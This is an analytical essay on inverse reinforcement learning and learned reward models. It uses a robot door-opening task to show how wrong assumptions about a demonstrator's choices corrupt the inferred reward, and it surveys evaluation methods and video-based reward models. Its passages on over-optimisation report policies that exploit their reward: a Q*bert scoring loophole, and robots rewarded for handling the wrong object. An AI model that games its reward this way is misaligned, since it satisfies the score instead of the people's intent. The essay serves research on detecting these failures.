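Inverse reinforcement learning treats a demonstration as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted. A reward becomes more likely if it makes the recorded behaviour a good choice among the alternatives. When a person opens the door to 1.3 radians and ends the episode, the reward an evaluator should infer depends on what else the person could have done. If the evaluator gets the alternatives wrong, the learned reward model can penalise an outcome the person would have liked.

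### A choice as evidence

The choice set, $C$, contains the behaviours a demonstrator could have chosen from. Most methods assume that people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use this formula for the probability that a person with reward $r$ picks behaviour $c$:

$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

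Here $r(c)$ is the total reward that $c$ earns, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always picks the best option. Researchers call this the Boltzmann or noisy-rational model. Bayes' rule then updates the evaluator's belief in each candidate reward:

$$P(r\mid c,C)\propto P(c\mid r,C)\,P(r)$$

The choice set determines which options the denominator sums over. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging stands out, and never notices a cheaper packet with more in it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

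### Two explanations for the same stop

Suppose the door stands at 1.3 radians and opening it fully would take 20 more steps. An evaluator considers two rewards equally likely and sets the rationality parameter to 1. Under the "time reward", a fully open door is worth 2 more than a door at 1.3 radians, but the 20 extra steps subtract 4. Under the "corridor reward", a fully open door is worth 2 less, perhaps because it blocks a corridor, and the number of steps has no effect.

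If the person was free to stop, stopping scores 0 and pushing on scores −2 under both rewards. The probability of stopping is therefore the same under both, $1/(1+e^{-2})\approx 0.88$, so seeing the person stop leaves the evaluator's belief at 50:50.

Now suppose the evaluator's program uses a fixed length for every episode. It treats stopping as choosing to hold the door still, so the 20 steps pass and add a penalty of 4 whatever the person does. Under the time reward, holding still now scores −4 and pushing on scores −2.

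| Assumption | Reward | Score for stopping or holding | Score for pushing on | Probability of the observed stop | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person could stop | Time | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| The person could stop | Corridor | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Fixed length | Time | −4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Fixed length | Corridor | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

This error changes how the evaluator ranks imitators. An imitator in the Adroit task must act for 200 steps anyway, so a person with the time reward would prefer imitator B, which opens the door fully, to imitator A, which holds it at 1.3 radians, by 2 points. But averaged over the mistaken beliefs, B's learned reward is about 1.5 points below A's. With the correct choice set, the average difference is 0, which is right for an evaluator who can't yet tell the two rewards apart.

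More recordings make the mistake worse. Suppose 25 people have the time reward, and 22 stop while three push on, which is about what the model predicts. Under the fixed-length assumption, each stop multiplies the odds in favour of the corridor reward by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and each decision to push on divides them by the same amount. After all 25 recordings, the odds are $e^{38}$, or about 30 million billion to one, in favour of the wrong reward.

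Freedman and colleagues note that a program can easily detect a choice outside the assumed choice set, and they advise falling back on a safe default policy when this happens. A program that expects 200 steps should treat a recording that ends at step 110 as such a choice. Padding the recording to 200 steps prevents the program from detecting the early stop and keeps the false assumption that the demonstrator could not stop early.

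Modeling the stop explicitly is better. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) does this for a person who can switch off a robot. The person chooses between a halted trajectory and the trajectory the robot would have followed. An evaluator of the door recordings can add a similar option to stop at every step. The stop can lead to an absorbing state, but the evaluator must also count each earlier step as a choice to continue.

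Some models of stopping do not suit these recordings. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops together. In its model, a stop means that a supervisor has interrupted an agent that was performing badly, and it becomes more likely as the agent's mistakes accumulate. An evaluator who used this model for people finishing the door task would mistake their satisfaction for disapproval.

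### What demonstrations can and cannot settle

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which rewards remain possible when an evaluator knows the demonstrator's whole policy, meaning the probability of each action in every state. Recordings of the demonstrator can't provide more information than this, however many there are.

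A noisy-rational demonstrator's behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous in two ways. The behaviour stays the same if we add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, or if we redistribute reward among chance outcomes without changing its expected value. For example, if the latch slips on half of all attempts, a reward of 2 for success and 0 for a slip produces the same behaviour as a reward of 1 for either outcome. Neither ambiguity matters if the evaluator uses the reward in the environment where the demonstrator acted, because all rewards that fit the behaviour rank every policy there in the same order.

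Recordings of a demonstrator who never makes a mistake identify the best behaviour but generally not the order of the others, and an evaluator usually has to compare imitators that all fall short of the best. Mistakes give information about how the other behaviours rank. In the toy door example, both candidate rewards explain a single push, but over five steps a second push would lose 3 points if a wide-open door is worthless, and only half a point if the sole drawback is the effort of pushing. If the choice is only between one push and two, a noisy-rational person with $\beta=1$ pushes twice about 5% of the time under the first reward and about 38% of the time under the second, so enough recordings would distinguish the two rewards.

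No number of recordings from one environment can distinguish the time reward from the corridor reward. Under both, stopping scores 2 points more than pushing on, so the comparison between the person's options is the same. The two rewards differ only when stopping no longer saves time, as is the case for the imitator. Skalse and Abate prove a more general result. If actions have different consequences in the new environment, some of the rewards that fit the demonstrations are as far apart there as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. This is a worst case, and the proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, but the loss of the stop option is a realistic example of the problem.

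An evaluator can tell the two rewards apart by changing the penalty for continuing. Suppose a looser hinge lets the person open the door fully in five steps, with a penalty of 1 instead of 4. Under the time reward, continuing to push now scores +1, and the probability of stopping falls to 0.27. Under the corridor reward, the probability of stopping stays at 0.88. If the person keeps pushing, the evaluator's belief in the time reward rises from 0.50 to 0.86.

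Research on stopping problems uses the same idea. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives inequalities that test whether an agent's stops in several environments are consistent with optimal stopping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes the data as stops from at least two environments with different stopping costs. In this work, the agent gathers observations until it is ready to decide, and its choices affect how many it gathers but not what they show. A hand that moves a door changes what it observes next, so the results don't carry over directly to that task.

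Kuchko (2025), in *DO-IQS*, needs only one environment but aims for less. The method estimates a reward $g$ for continuing and a separate reward $G$ for stopping. The demonstrator should stop in state $s$ when

$$G(s)\ge g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*(s')\bigr]$$

where $V^*(s')$ is the best total reward available from the next state. Many pairs of $g$ and $G$ explain the same stops, but the set of states where the demonstrator should stop is unique, so Kuchko evaluates the method on how well it recovers that set. For the door, this could show that 1.3 radians was enough for the person to stop. It couldn't show whether the person would have liked the door wider.

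Stops are also rare, with only 25 in the 6,729 steps of the complete human door recordings. A program that always predicted "continue" would be right more than 99% of the time. Kuchko therefore repeats the stop examples during training and uses balanced accuracy, which gives stopping and continuing equal weight.

### Getting the choice set wrong

Freedman and colleagues classify errors in the choice set by whether the assumed set has fewer options than the real one, more options, or a partly different selection. They also classify them by whether the person could have shown the best behaviour found in either set.

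The experiments covered five combinations in four simulated grid worlds containing lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from the real choice set, and a simulated robot inferred the reward using the wrong choice set. The table gives the mean regret, which is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real choice set. Each class had 24 trials.

| Class | Assumed choice set | Could the person show the best behaviour? | Mean regret |
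|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly different | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Too large | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly different | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so most errors made no difference to what the robot did. The errors in A1 and A2 also cancel out exactly, because swapping the real and assumed choice sets turns one class into the other. The person would give the same demonstration either way, so any harm in one case is an equal benefit in the other. These errors are therefore harmless on average if both directions are equally likely, but a single error can still do harm.

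In class B3, the person's demonstration can be the worst of the options the robot assumes the person had. In one example, the person had only two poor routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. Every alternative the robot considered was shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person liked lava and long routes, when the person actually disliked both. The largest regret in this class was 24.7.

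Another of their experiments resembles the door problem. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people may take "goal" to mean "end". One route avoided the lava but didn't end at the goal, so the person never considered it and demonstrated a long route through lava. The robot assumed the person had rejected the safer route, and its regret was 0.666. In both cases, a wrong assumption about how an episode could end led to a wrong conclusion about what the person valued.

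Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a choice set that is too large, but Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend one that is too small. In their example, a person uses a joystick to make a robot arm carry coffee and can't avoid spilling most of it. If the robot assumes that the person could have kept the cup upright, it infers that the person wanted to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when the demonstrator always picks the best available option, a choice set that is too large can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while with one that is too small, the robot at worst learns nothing.

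The two recommendations fit different demonstrators. In Freedman and colleagues' experiment, a large choice set helped when the person could show the best behaviour (A2) and did harm when the person couldn't (B2). The coffee carrier is an example of B2. To choose between the recommendations, an evaluator of the door task therefore needs to know whether people could have opened the door fully.

The absence of such recordings doesn't settle the question. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person with a rationality parameter of 5 chooses between two options, one clearly better, there is at most a 29% chance that 50 demonstrations include the worse one. For 25 demonstrations, the number in the door data, their formula gives 15%.

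The method builds a small choice set from the demonstrations. For each recording, it generates versions with random disturbances, with fewer joystick commands and with steadier commands, assuming that anyone who managed the original could also have managed these. The robot then looks for a reward that makes the original better than its simpler versions.

Ten students tested the method by teaching a robot arm to drop rubbish in a bin, stack a marker and carry coffee. The researchers made each task impossible to demonstrate properly, for instance by tilting the cup whenever the arm moved sideways. The method estimated the true reward more accurately than either a method that assumed people could demonstrate anything or one that used only random disturbances, and the students also rated it higher.

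The study tested people who couldn't do what they wanted, not people who wanted something else. In the door task, simpler versions of a recording would mostly leave the door shut or less open, so the method would probably learn that opening the door wider is better. That would be correct for someone who struggled to push the door further, but exactly wrong for someone with the corridor reward.

### Methods that try to beat the demonstrator

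Ranked demonstrations can provide more information about the reward than equally good ones. T-REX, an earlier method, takes demonstrations ordered from worst to best and fits a reward whose totals follow the same order. It applies the noisy-rational formula to each pair, with the two demonstrations as the options. If a person ranks a recording of a fully open door below an equally long recording of a door at 1.3 radians, the ranking is evidence for the corridor reward over the time reward.

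In theory, few comparisons are needed to infer the reward. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* shows that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each random comparison halves the range of possible weights on average, so seven would remove about 99% of it. Comparisons between real recordings aren't random in the required sense, and the paper calls sampling comparisons that way infeasible in practice.

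The paper's own method, D-REX, produces the rankings without asking people for them. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, runs that policy with increasing amounts of random action, and ranks attempts with less noise higher. From a single demonstration of a simulated robot, the researchers produced 100 ranked attempts at 20 noise levels. They then fitted a reward to the ranking and trained a new policy on that reward.

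The new policies beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, they achieved a return of 2,072, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they achieved 973, compared with 188. These figures come from the best of three training runs.

The demonstrators were programs that the researchers had partly trained on the benchmark's reward, and they graded the new policies by the same reward. The experiments show that D-REX can make up for a demonstrator's lack of skill, but they didn't include demonstrators with a different goal.

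The paper's theory also relies on lack of skill. If $R^*$ is the true reward and $\epsilon$ is the error in the learned one, a new policy $\hat\pi$ is certain to beat the demonstrations when

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\mathcal{D})>\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\|\epsilon\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $J(\pi^*)$ is the best possible expected return under $R^*$, $J(\mathcal{D})$ is the demonstrations' average return, and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the new policy's feature totals are from those of the best policy. The left side is how much the demonstrator could improve. It is zero, by the demonstrator's own standard, if they opened the door exactly as they intended.

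Noise can't reveal this kind of difference. Random actions make the cloned hand fumble the latch, so the noisier attempts mostly leave the door shut. The program would learn from the ranking that open is better than shut, but it would learn little about whether opening the door 1.3 radians is better than opening it fully. If the learned reward extrapolated the trend, the new policy would open the door fully and get an excellent benchmark score.

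In the video game Q*bert, the D-REX policy scored 22,544 by using a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, while the best demonstration scored 850. This is an improvement if only points matter, but few people who demonstrate a game would want an imitator to learn that trick.

### Wrong assumptions about noise and patience

Even with the right choice set, an evaluator may have the wrong model of how people choose. Skalse and Abate find that a wrong rationality parameter in the noisy-rational model rescales the learned reward but doesn't change the ranking of policies. No other error preserves the ranking in every case. A model that assumes perfect choices isn't robust to any error. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Orsini and colleagues as evidence that human data differ visibly from data generated by these standard models.

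The tolerance for a wrong rationality parameter depends on the evaluator knowing the demonstrator's whole policy. With little data, a wrong parameter can greatly reduce performance. In a small grid world with one demonstration, Baur and colleagues generated noisier behaviour than they had assumed in their model. Performance fell from 95.0 to 9.9, on a scale where 0 is random and 100 is about the best possible. When they added comparisons, ratings and stops, it fell only from 100 to 50. The combined method kept at least 90% of its performance when they corrupted any one of the other three sources instead, so it was most sensitive to errors in the demonstrations. All the feedback was simulated.

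*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) explains that assuming an optimal demonstrator leaves fewer possible rewards than allowing for a suboptimal one. The stricter assumption makes the answer look more precise without removing the uncertainty, and it may increase the unknown error from having the wrong model of the demonstrator.

Another assumption is how much the demonstrator cares about later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, a benefit 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value, while at 0.9 it keeps 12%. Impatience could therefore also explain why the demonstrator left the door at 1.3 radians. Skalse and Abate prove that, in the worst case, even a tiny error in the discount factor leads to a very different learned reward.

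One response is to learn the discount factor along with the reward. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the value used in learning the effective discount factor, and the time span it implies the effective horizon. They found that the best value is often lower than the demonstrator's own. If $\gamma_0$ is the demonstrator's discount factor and $\gamma$ a lower one used in learning, they show that the imitator's loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

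$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{2\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}$$

$N$ is the number of recorded steps, $|S|$ the number of states, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor $\gamma$. The square-root term reflects overfitting and grows with $\gamma$, because a longer horizon allows more policies to fit the same few recordings. The remaining term is the loss from planning less far ahead than the demonstrator did, and it is zero when $\gamma=\gamma_0$.

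The formula shows why a middle value might work best, but it is too loose for choosing one. With $\gamma_0=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss term for the shorter horizon alone is $90R_{\max}$, while no policy can have a return above $100R_{\max}$.

Xu and colleagues instead choose the discount factor by cross-validation. They learn a reward from 80% of the recorded steps at each of 20 candidate values, then keep the value whose policy best predicts the actions in the remaining 20%. On four types of small grid world with a true discount factor of 0.99, the best value was below 0.99 for every amount of data they tried. As they added data, the best value fell sharply at first and then rose.

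This makes the method useful for training an imitator but unreliable for inferring what the demonstrator wanted. The researchers judged each reward by how often its policy chose the demonstrator's action, and a reward can do well on that test without matching what the demonstrator wanted. The chosen discount factor also depends on how many recordings are available, which is unrelated to the demonstrator's patience. An evaluator who took it as a measure of patience could blame an early stop on impatience only because there were too few recordings.

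## Testing a learned reward model before using it as a score

A learned reward model can fit every demonstration and still score other behaviour wrongly, for example because the evaluator misjudged what else the demonstrator could have done. An evaluator can catch many such errors before grading any imitator. Checking the model's scores on a few dozen chosen trajectories takes the least work. Measuring the model's distance from a reference reward takes more, because someone has to supply the reference. Training a policy on the model takes the most work, but it can expose errors in states that don't appear in any recording.

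### Probe pairs

A probe pair is two trajectories where the demonstrator prefers one but the other earns more environment reward. Imitators A and B produce such a pair for the person who wanted the door at 1.3 radians. A holds the door there, while B keeps pushing and earns a higher return. A model that gives B a higher total has not learned this person's objective, however well it does on other comparisons.

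If the demonstrator wanted the door fully open, testing the reward model requires different probes. Suppose that in one attempt the door stands at 1.2 radians for the last 100 steps. In another, the hand struggles with the latch but has the door fully open for the last 20 steps. Ignoring penalties, the environment reward gives the first attempt at least 1,000 points and the second little more than 400, although only the second did what the demonstrator wanted.

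Pairs drawn at random will contain few such cases. Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 100 pairs, and the demonstrator and the environment reward disagree on 10 of them:

| Kind of pair | Number | Model agrees with the demonstrator | Model agrees with the environment reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator and environment agree | 90 | 88 | 88 |
| Demonstrator and environment disagree | 10 | 2 | 8 |
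| All | 100 | 90 | 96 |

The model agrees with the demonstrator 90% of the time, but so would the environment reward, which is right on the 90 ordinary pairs and wrong on the other 10. The overall figure is therefore no reason to think the model is better than the reward it was supposed to replace.

Ten disagreements are also too few for a precise estimate. With 2 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 3% to 56%. With 10 out of 50, it runs from about 10% to 34%. It makes sense to collect disagreements deliberately and report them separately. The two trajectories in a pair should also have the same length, starting position and camera view. Otherwise the model may rank them correctly for an irrelevant reason.

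Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the same principle on a large scale in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They used 1,117 videos of real robots to test 27 models that grade robot behaviour, and built sets of contrasting cases from the videos. In one set, some robots make the right movements without the right effect, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper. Another includes objects put in the wrong place, and a third includes successes that the robot later undoes. The researchers note that a random sample of robot attempts would contain few such cases.

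A reward model's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on rare cases. In one test, about nine in ten changes in a task's state were advances and the rest were setbacks, so labelling every change an advance would be right about 90% of the time. Robometer-4B, a model that estimates progress from video, got the direction right 81% of the time but recognised only 26% of the setbacks.

### Distances between reward functions

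Probe pairs test a model on a handful of trajectories. A reward distance compares it with a reference reward over a whole range of states and actions, after removing differences that don't change which behaviour is best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues proposed one such measure, EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, in 2020. It first converts each reward $R$ to a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

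Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn independently from distributions that the evaluator chooses. If someone adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, the extra terms cancel and the standard form stays the same. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions, which ignores differences in scale. The distance is

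$$d=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

It is 0 for rewards that differ only in these harmless ways and 1 for exact opposites.

In the toy door example, suppose the demonstrator's reward is 1 for each step that starts with the door ajar and 0 otherwise. A learned model gives 2 for those steps and adds a bonus for progress, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Phi$ equal to 0, 10 and 20 for shut, ajar and wide open. Waiting beside a door that is ajar earns $2+9-10=1$. Pushing it wide open earns $2+18-10=10$, and each later step of waiting there earns $18-20=-2$. Over an endless episode, waiting beside the ajar door earns a discounted total of 10, while pushing and then waiting earns −8. The model therefore ranks waiting above pushing, as the demonstrator's reward does, even though the push earns more in a single step.

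The table gives the EPIC distances for this model and two others, with the three door positions equally likely:

| Learned model | Distance from the demonstrator's reward | Distance from the environment reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for ajar, plus the progress bonus | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 for ajar or wide open | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Copy of the environment reward | 0.81 | 0 |

Both columns are correct, but they rank the models in opposite orders. An evaluator who used the environment reward as the reference would reject the model that matches the demonstrator perfectly and keep the one that copies the environment reward. The right reference is the demonstrator's own reward, but an evaluator who could write that down would not need to learn a reward model.

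Reward distances are still useful in two situations. A researcher can test a learning method on simulated demonstrators whose reward is known, including ones who can stop early. An evaluator can also fit two models to different halves of the demonstrations and measure the distance between them. A large distance means at least one model is wrong, but a small one is weaker evidence that both are right, because they could share a mistaken assumption about the demonstrator.

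A reward model with a distance of 0 can still rank policies wrongly when episodes are short. The progress bonus doesn't change the ranking over an endless episode, but after five steps it leaves a remainder that depends on the door's final position. With discounting, the first model in the table gives 12.1 to the policy that pushes once and 13.6 to the policy that pushes twice, while the demonstrator's reward gives 3.1 and 0.9, so the model reverses their order. Scoring the episodes with $C(R)$ instead of the raw output restores the right order in this example.

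EPIC also ignores the environment's transition probabilities, so it can give a nonzero distance between two rewards that rank every policy in the same order, such as the two equivalent rewards for the slipping latch. Skalse, Abate and colleagues introduced a family of measures called STARC in 2023 to fix this. A STARC measure uses the transition probabilities to put each reward in a standard form, rescales the results to the same size and measures the distance between them. The distance is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way.

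The researchers also proved that a small STARC distance guarantees low regret, which is the true reward lost by following the wrong reward. A large distance means that a large loss is possible. These guarantees again require a reference, and the measures also need the transition probabilities, which are easier to obtain for a grid world than for the simulated Adroit hand.

### Training a policy on the learned reward

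A reward model with a low average error on recorded data can still lead to a bad policy. In a 2024 paper on the perils of optimising learned rewards, Fluri, Lang and colleagues proved that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret if the data cover every possible transition. But for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions for which a model with that error leads to a policy with high regret. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, does not remove the problem in general.

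A simple inequality shows where the trouble comes from. Let $e(s,a)$ be the model's error for a state and action, $\rho_{\text{data}}$ the share of recorded steps spent there and $\rho_\pi$ the share for the policy being judged. Then

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,|e(s,a)|\le\left(\max_{s,a}\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_{\text{data}}(s,a)}\right)\sum_{s,a}\rho_{\text{data}}(s,a)\,|e(s,a)|$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1 point too many whenever the door is past 1.35 radians and is exactly right otherwise. If the door is past that angle in 1% of the recorded steps, the model's average error on the data is only 0.01. An existing imitator that spends 2% of its steps past that angle gets an average of 0.02 extra points per step, which will rarely change its rank. But training a policy on the model rewards it for moving the door past that angle. If the policy spends 85% of its steps there, it gets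 an average of 0.85 extra points per step.

A reward model can be good enough to grade existing policies but fail when someone trains a policy against it. Choosing the top scorer among thousands of existing policies carries an intermediate risk, because the search also tends to find policies that the model overrates. Liang and colleagues conclude from their survey that the accuracy a reward model needs grows with the optimisation pressure on it. Ranking whole attempts requires the least accuracy, and full policy training requires the most.

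Training a policy on the learned reward is a useful test even if the model will only be used for grading, because it can expose errors that the evaluator didn't think to check for. The evaluator should then watch the episodes with the highest learned scores. In the earlier example, it is a good sign if the hand opens the door to 1.3 radians and keeps it there. If the hand pushes the door to the stopper, the model has probably learned that wider is always better. If it closes the door and opens it again, the model may be rewarding the same progress twice.

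*SOLE-R1* (2026), which presents a video-based reward model for training robots, separates two causes of a bad result by comparing success according to the reward model with true success. If the reward model reports high success but true success is low, the policy has exploited the reward. If both are low, the reward may be too flat or noisy to learn from. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed in the first way when used as rewards, while the paper's own model more often failed in the second. The second kind of failure is less worrying for an evaluator who only wants a grade, because the model usually rated failed attempts as failures.

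### A measured case of over-optimisation

*CriticHack* (2026) reports a case in which a policy improved and exploited its reward at the same time. The researchers further trained a robot policy with Robometer's score as the reward. The share of successful attempts rose, but so did the share in which the robot handled the wrong object. When they trained the same policy on the simulator's signal for task completion, only successes increased.

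The training passed both common checks. Robometer still separated successes from failures, and the policy's success rate went up. This happened because the reward scored failures unevenly. Most failed attempts made little progress and scored low, but handling the wrong object looked like progress and scored far above average.

The training method in question penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. In theory, the best policy under that penalty makes each outcome more or less common according to its score:

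$$\pi^*(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(\tau)$ is the starting policy's probability of producing the attempt $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ is the attempt's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The following invented numbers, with $\beta=0.25$, show the effect:

| Outcome | Score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 10% | 54% |
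| Wrong object | 0.8 | 5% | 18% |
| Little progress | 0.2 | 85% | 28% |

The reward model ranks success above handling the wrong object, yet wrong-object attempts more than triple. This can happen because they need only score higher than the attempts they replace, most of which made little progress. An imitator that pushes the door too far could benefit in the same way, because overshooting looks much more like success than a shut door does. An evaluator who trains a policy on a learned reward should therefore count each type of failure as well as the success rate.

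### General-purpose models that grade robot videos

Robometer is one of a new group of reward models that score a robot's performance from a video and a written instruction. Most build on vision-language models, which are neural networks trained on images and text. They appeal to evaluators because they don't require a new reward for each task or access to the simulator's reward. An evaluator could, in principle, state the demonstrator's objective directly in the instruction.

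In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to grade a complete attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of the available recordings were successful demonstrations, so they created failures from them. They changed a video's instruction so that the robot had done only part of the task or the wrong one. They also cut videos short to create incomplete attempts. A smaller source, RoboArena, supplied real robot attempts that people had scored for progress.

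In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than a million recordings to estimate progress at every frame. In a demonstration with $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$. The model also learns to predict which of two attempts at a task is better, so it can train on failed attempts that have no progress labels. Some training videos run backwards for part of their length, to teach the model that progress can be lost. Both videos in a comparison have eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a sign of quality.

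Both models treat the end of a demonstration as full completion. RoboReward gives every demonstration from its main source a 5, and Robometer's progress target reaches 1 at the last frame. Robometer reports that some operators kept recording after finishing the task, so ten recordings from each source were inspected to estimate where the task ended. This corrects for recordings that ran too long, but not for demonstrators who stopped before completing the task described in the instruction.

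For the person who left the door at 1.3 radians, the maximum score would be correct at the end of the recording. But a general-purpose reward model is trained on data from many people, so its scores reflect how demonstrators in general follow the instruction. It may give the maximum score only to a wider opening, or it may give it to a much narrower one. Probe pairs from that demonstrator can show which.

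### How well their grades match human labels

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 videos. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error, at 0.67 of a grade. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69. Errors varied by source, from 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks to 1.39 on a set in which two arms handle a towel.

The labeling method probably makes some of these results look better than they should. For the altered videos, GPT-5 mini helped plan the new instructions and checked the grades. One person then kept or discarded each example after seeing GPT-5 mini's reasoning. On the RoboArena videos, where the grades came from people who had watched the robot, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.86, slightly worse than the 0.85 of Qwen3-VL 8B, the base model for the larger RoboReward model. Qwen3-VL ranked only seventh overall. RoboReward still did best on these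 videos, but its lead over Qwen3-VL was 9%, compared with 25% overall.

A test on independent data was harder. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources and tested whether 13 models could tell which had succeeded. Scores are balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 0.77, and the larger RoboReward model scored 0.62. A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash had ranked 12th in Lee and colleagues' test. Models gave grades in that test and yes-or-no answers in *FailBench*, but a model's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

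*FailBench* tested models trained to detect failures. All five that could be compared directly with the general models they started from did worse than those models, probably because they had learned the signs of one collection of failures. An evaluator should therefore test a model on recordings from the robot and task at hand, even if its published accuracy is high.

Comparing whole attempts seems to work better than judging them one at a time. The Robometer paper uses Kendall's tau to measure agreement with the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64 in the paper's results table and 0.66 in its text, compared with 0.50 for the better of the two RoboReward models. If there were no ties, 0.64 would mean 82% of pairs were in the right order.

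On the 1,117 videos in the later survey, Robometer's figure fell to 0.47, and GPT-6.1 Sol led with 0.70. For each of the best three models, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one in at least three quarters of the tasks, while a random choice found the most complete attempt in fewer than half. Such models can already help an evaluator pick out promising attempts if the instruction describes what the demonstrator wanted.

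Learned reward models are much less reliable when they score progress during an attempt. A popular test checks whether a model's progress estimates rise over the course of successful videos. In the survey, a rule that ignored the video and reported only the elapsed time scored a perfect 1.00. The smaller RoboReward model scored 0.81 but recognised only 4% of setbacks. For nearly two thirds of the models, scores followed elapsed time more closely than the true state in most of the attempts that failed to finish or lost progress. An evaluator who sums such scores over an episode may be measuring little more than how long the robot has been moving.

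### Errors near the end of a task

Many of the errors concern the last moments of an attempt, which matter most for the door. Lee and colleagues describe three made by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed to reason about robots. In one video, the robot never grasped a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. In another, the robot pulled the drawer open and the model gave it 2. When the researchers asked the model to describe the second video, its description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. In the third video, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. The last frame showed the monkey above the towel, apparently still in the gripper, and the model again gave full marks.

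*FailBench* found a similar pattern. The models did well when they could judge success from which object had moved, but performed close to chance when it depended on whether two things had touched. None scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that involve a lot of contact. When the evidence was unclear, they tended to answer that the robot had succeeded, and asking for more reasoning did not help. Cropping the video to the part that showed the outcome raised the best model's score by 2.4 percentage points.

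A person who cares whether the door stops at 1.3 or 1.4 radians needs an even finer distinction. An evaluator could write the angle into the instruction, but violated constraints, such as an object in the wrong place, were the hardest cases for frame-by-frame scores in the survey. A bad camera view adds to the difficulty. None of the interfaces in the survey could report that the view was insufficient, and most models that compared two frames at a time kept reporting progress even when the video showed nothing of the task. For the simulated door, reading the hinge angle directly is far safer than relying on a learned reward model.

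Despite these errors, a policy can learn from the grades. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks using different rewards, then tested each policy in 20 attempts:

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| Larger RoboReward model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

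The person and RoboReward differed by five successes on the first task and two on the second, so chance could explain the gaps. Over three simulated tasks, the researchers also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. Neither result rules out the problem in *CriticHack*, because both are based on success counts that don't separate the types of failure. The Robometer team examined failures and found that RoboReward often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object, which ended episodes too soon and reinforced the mistake.

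### Equal scores for unequal demonstrations

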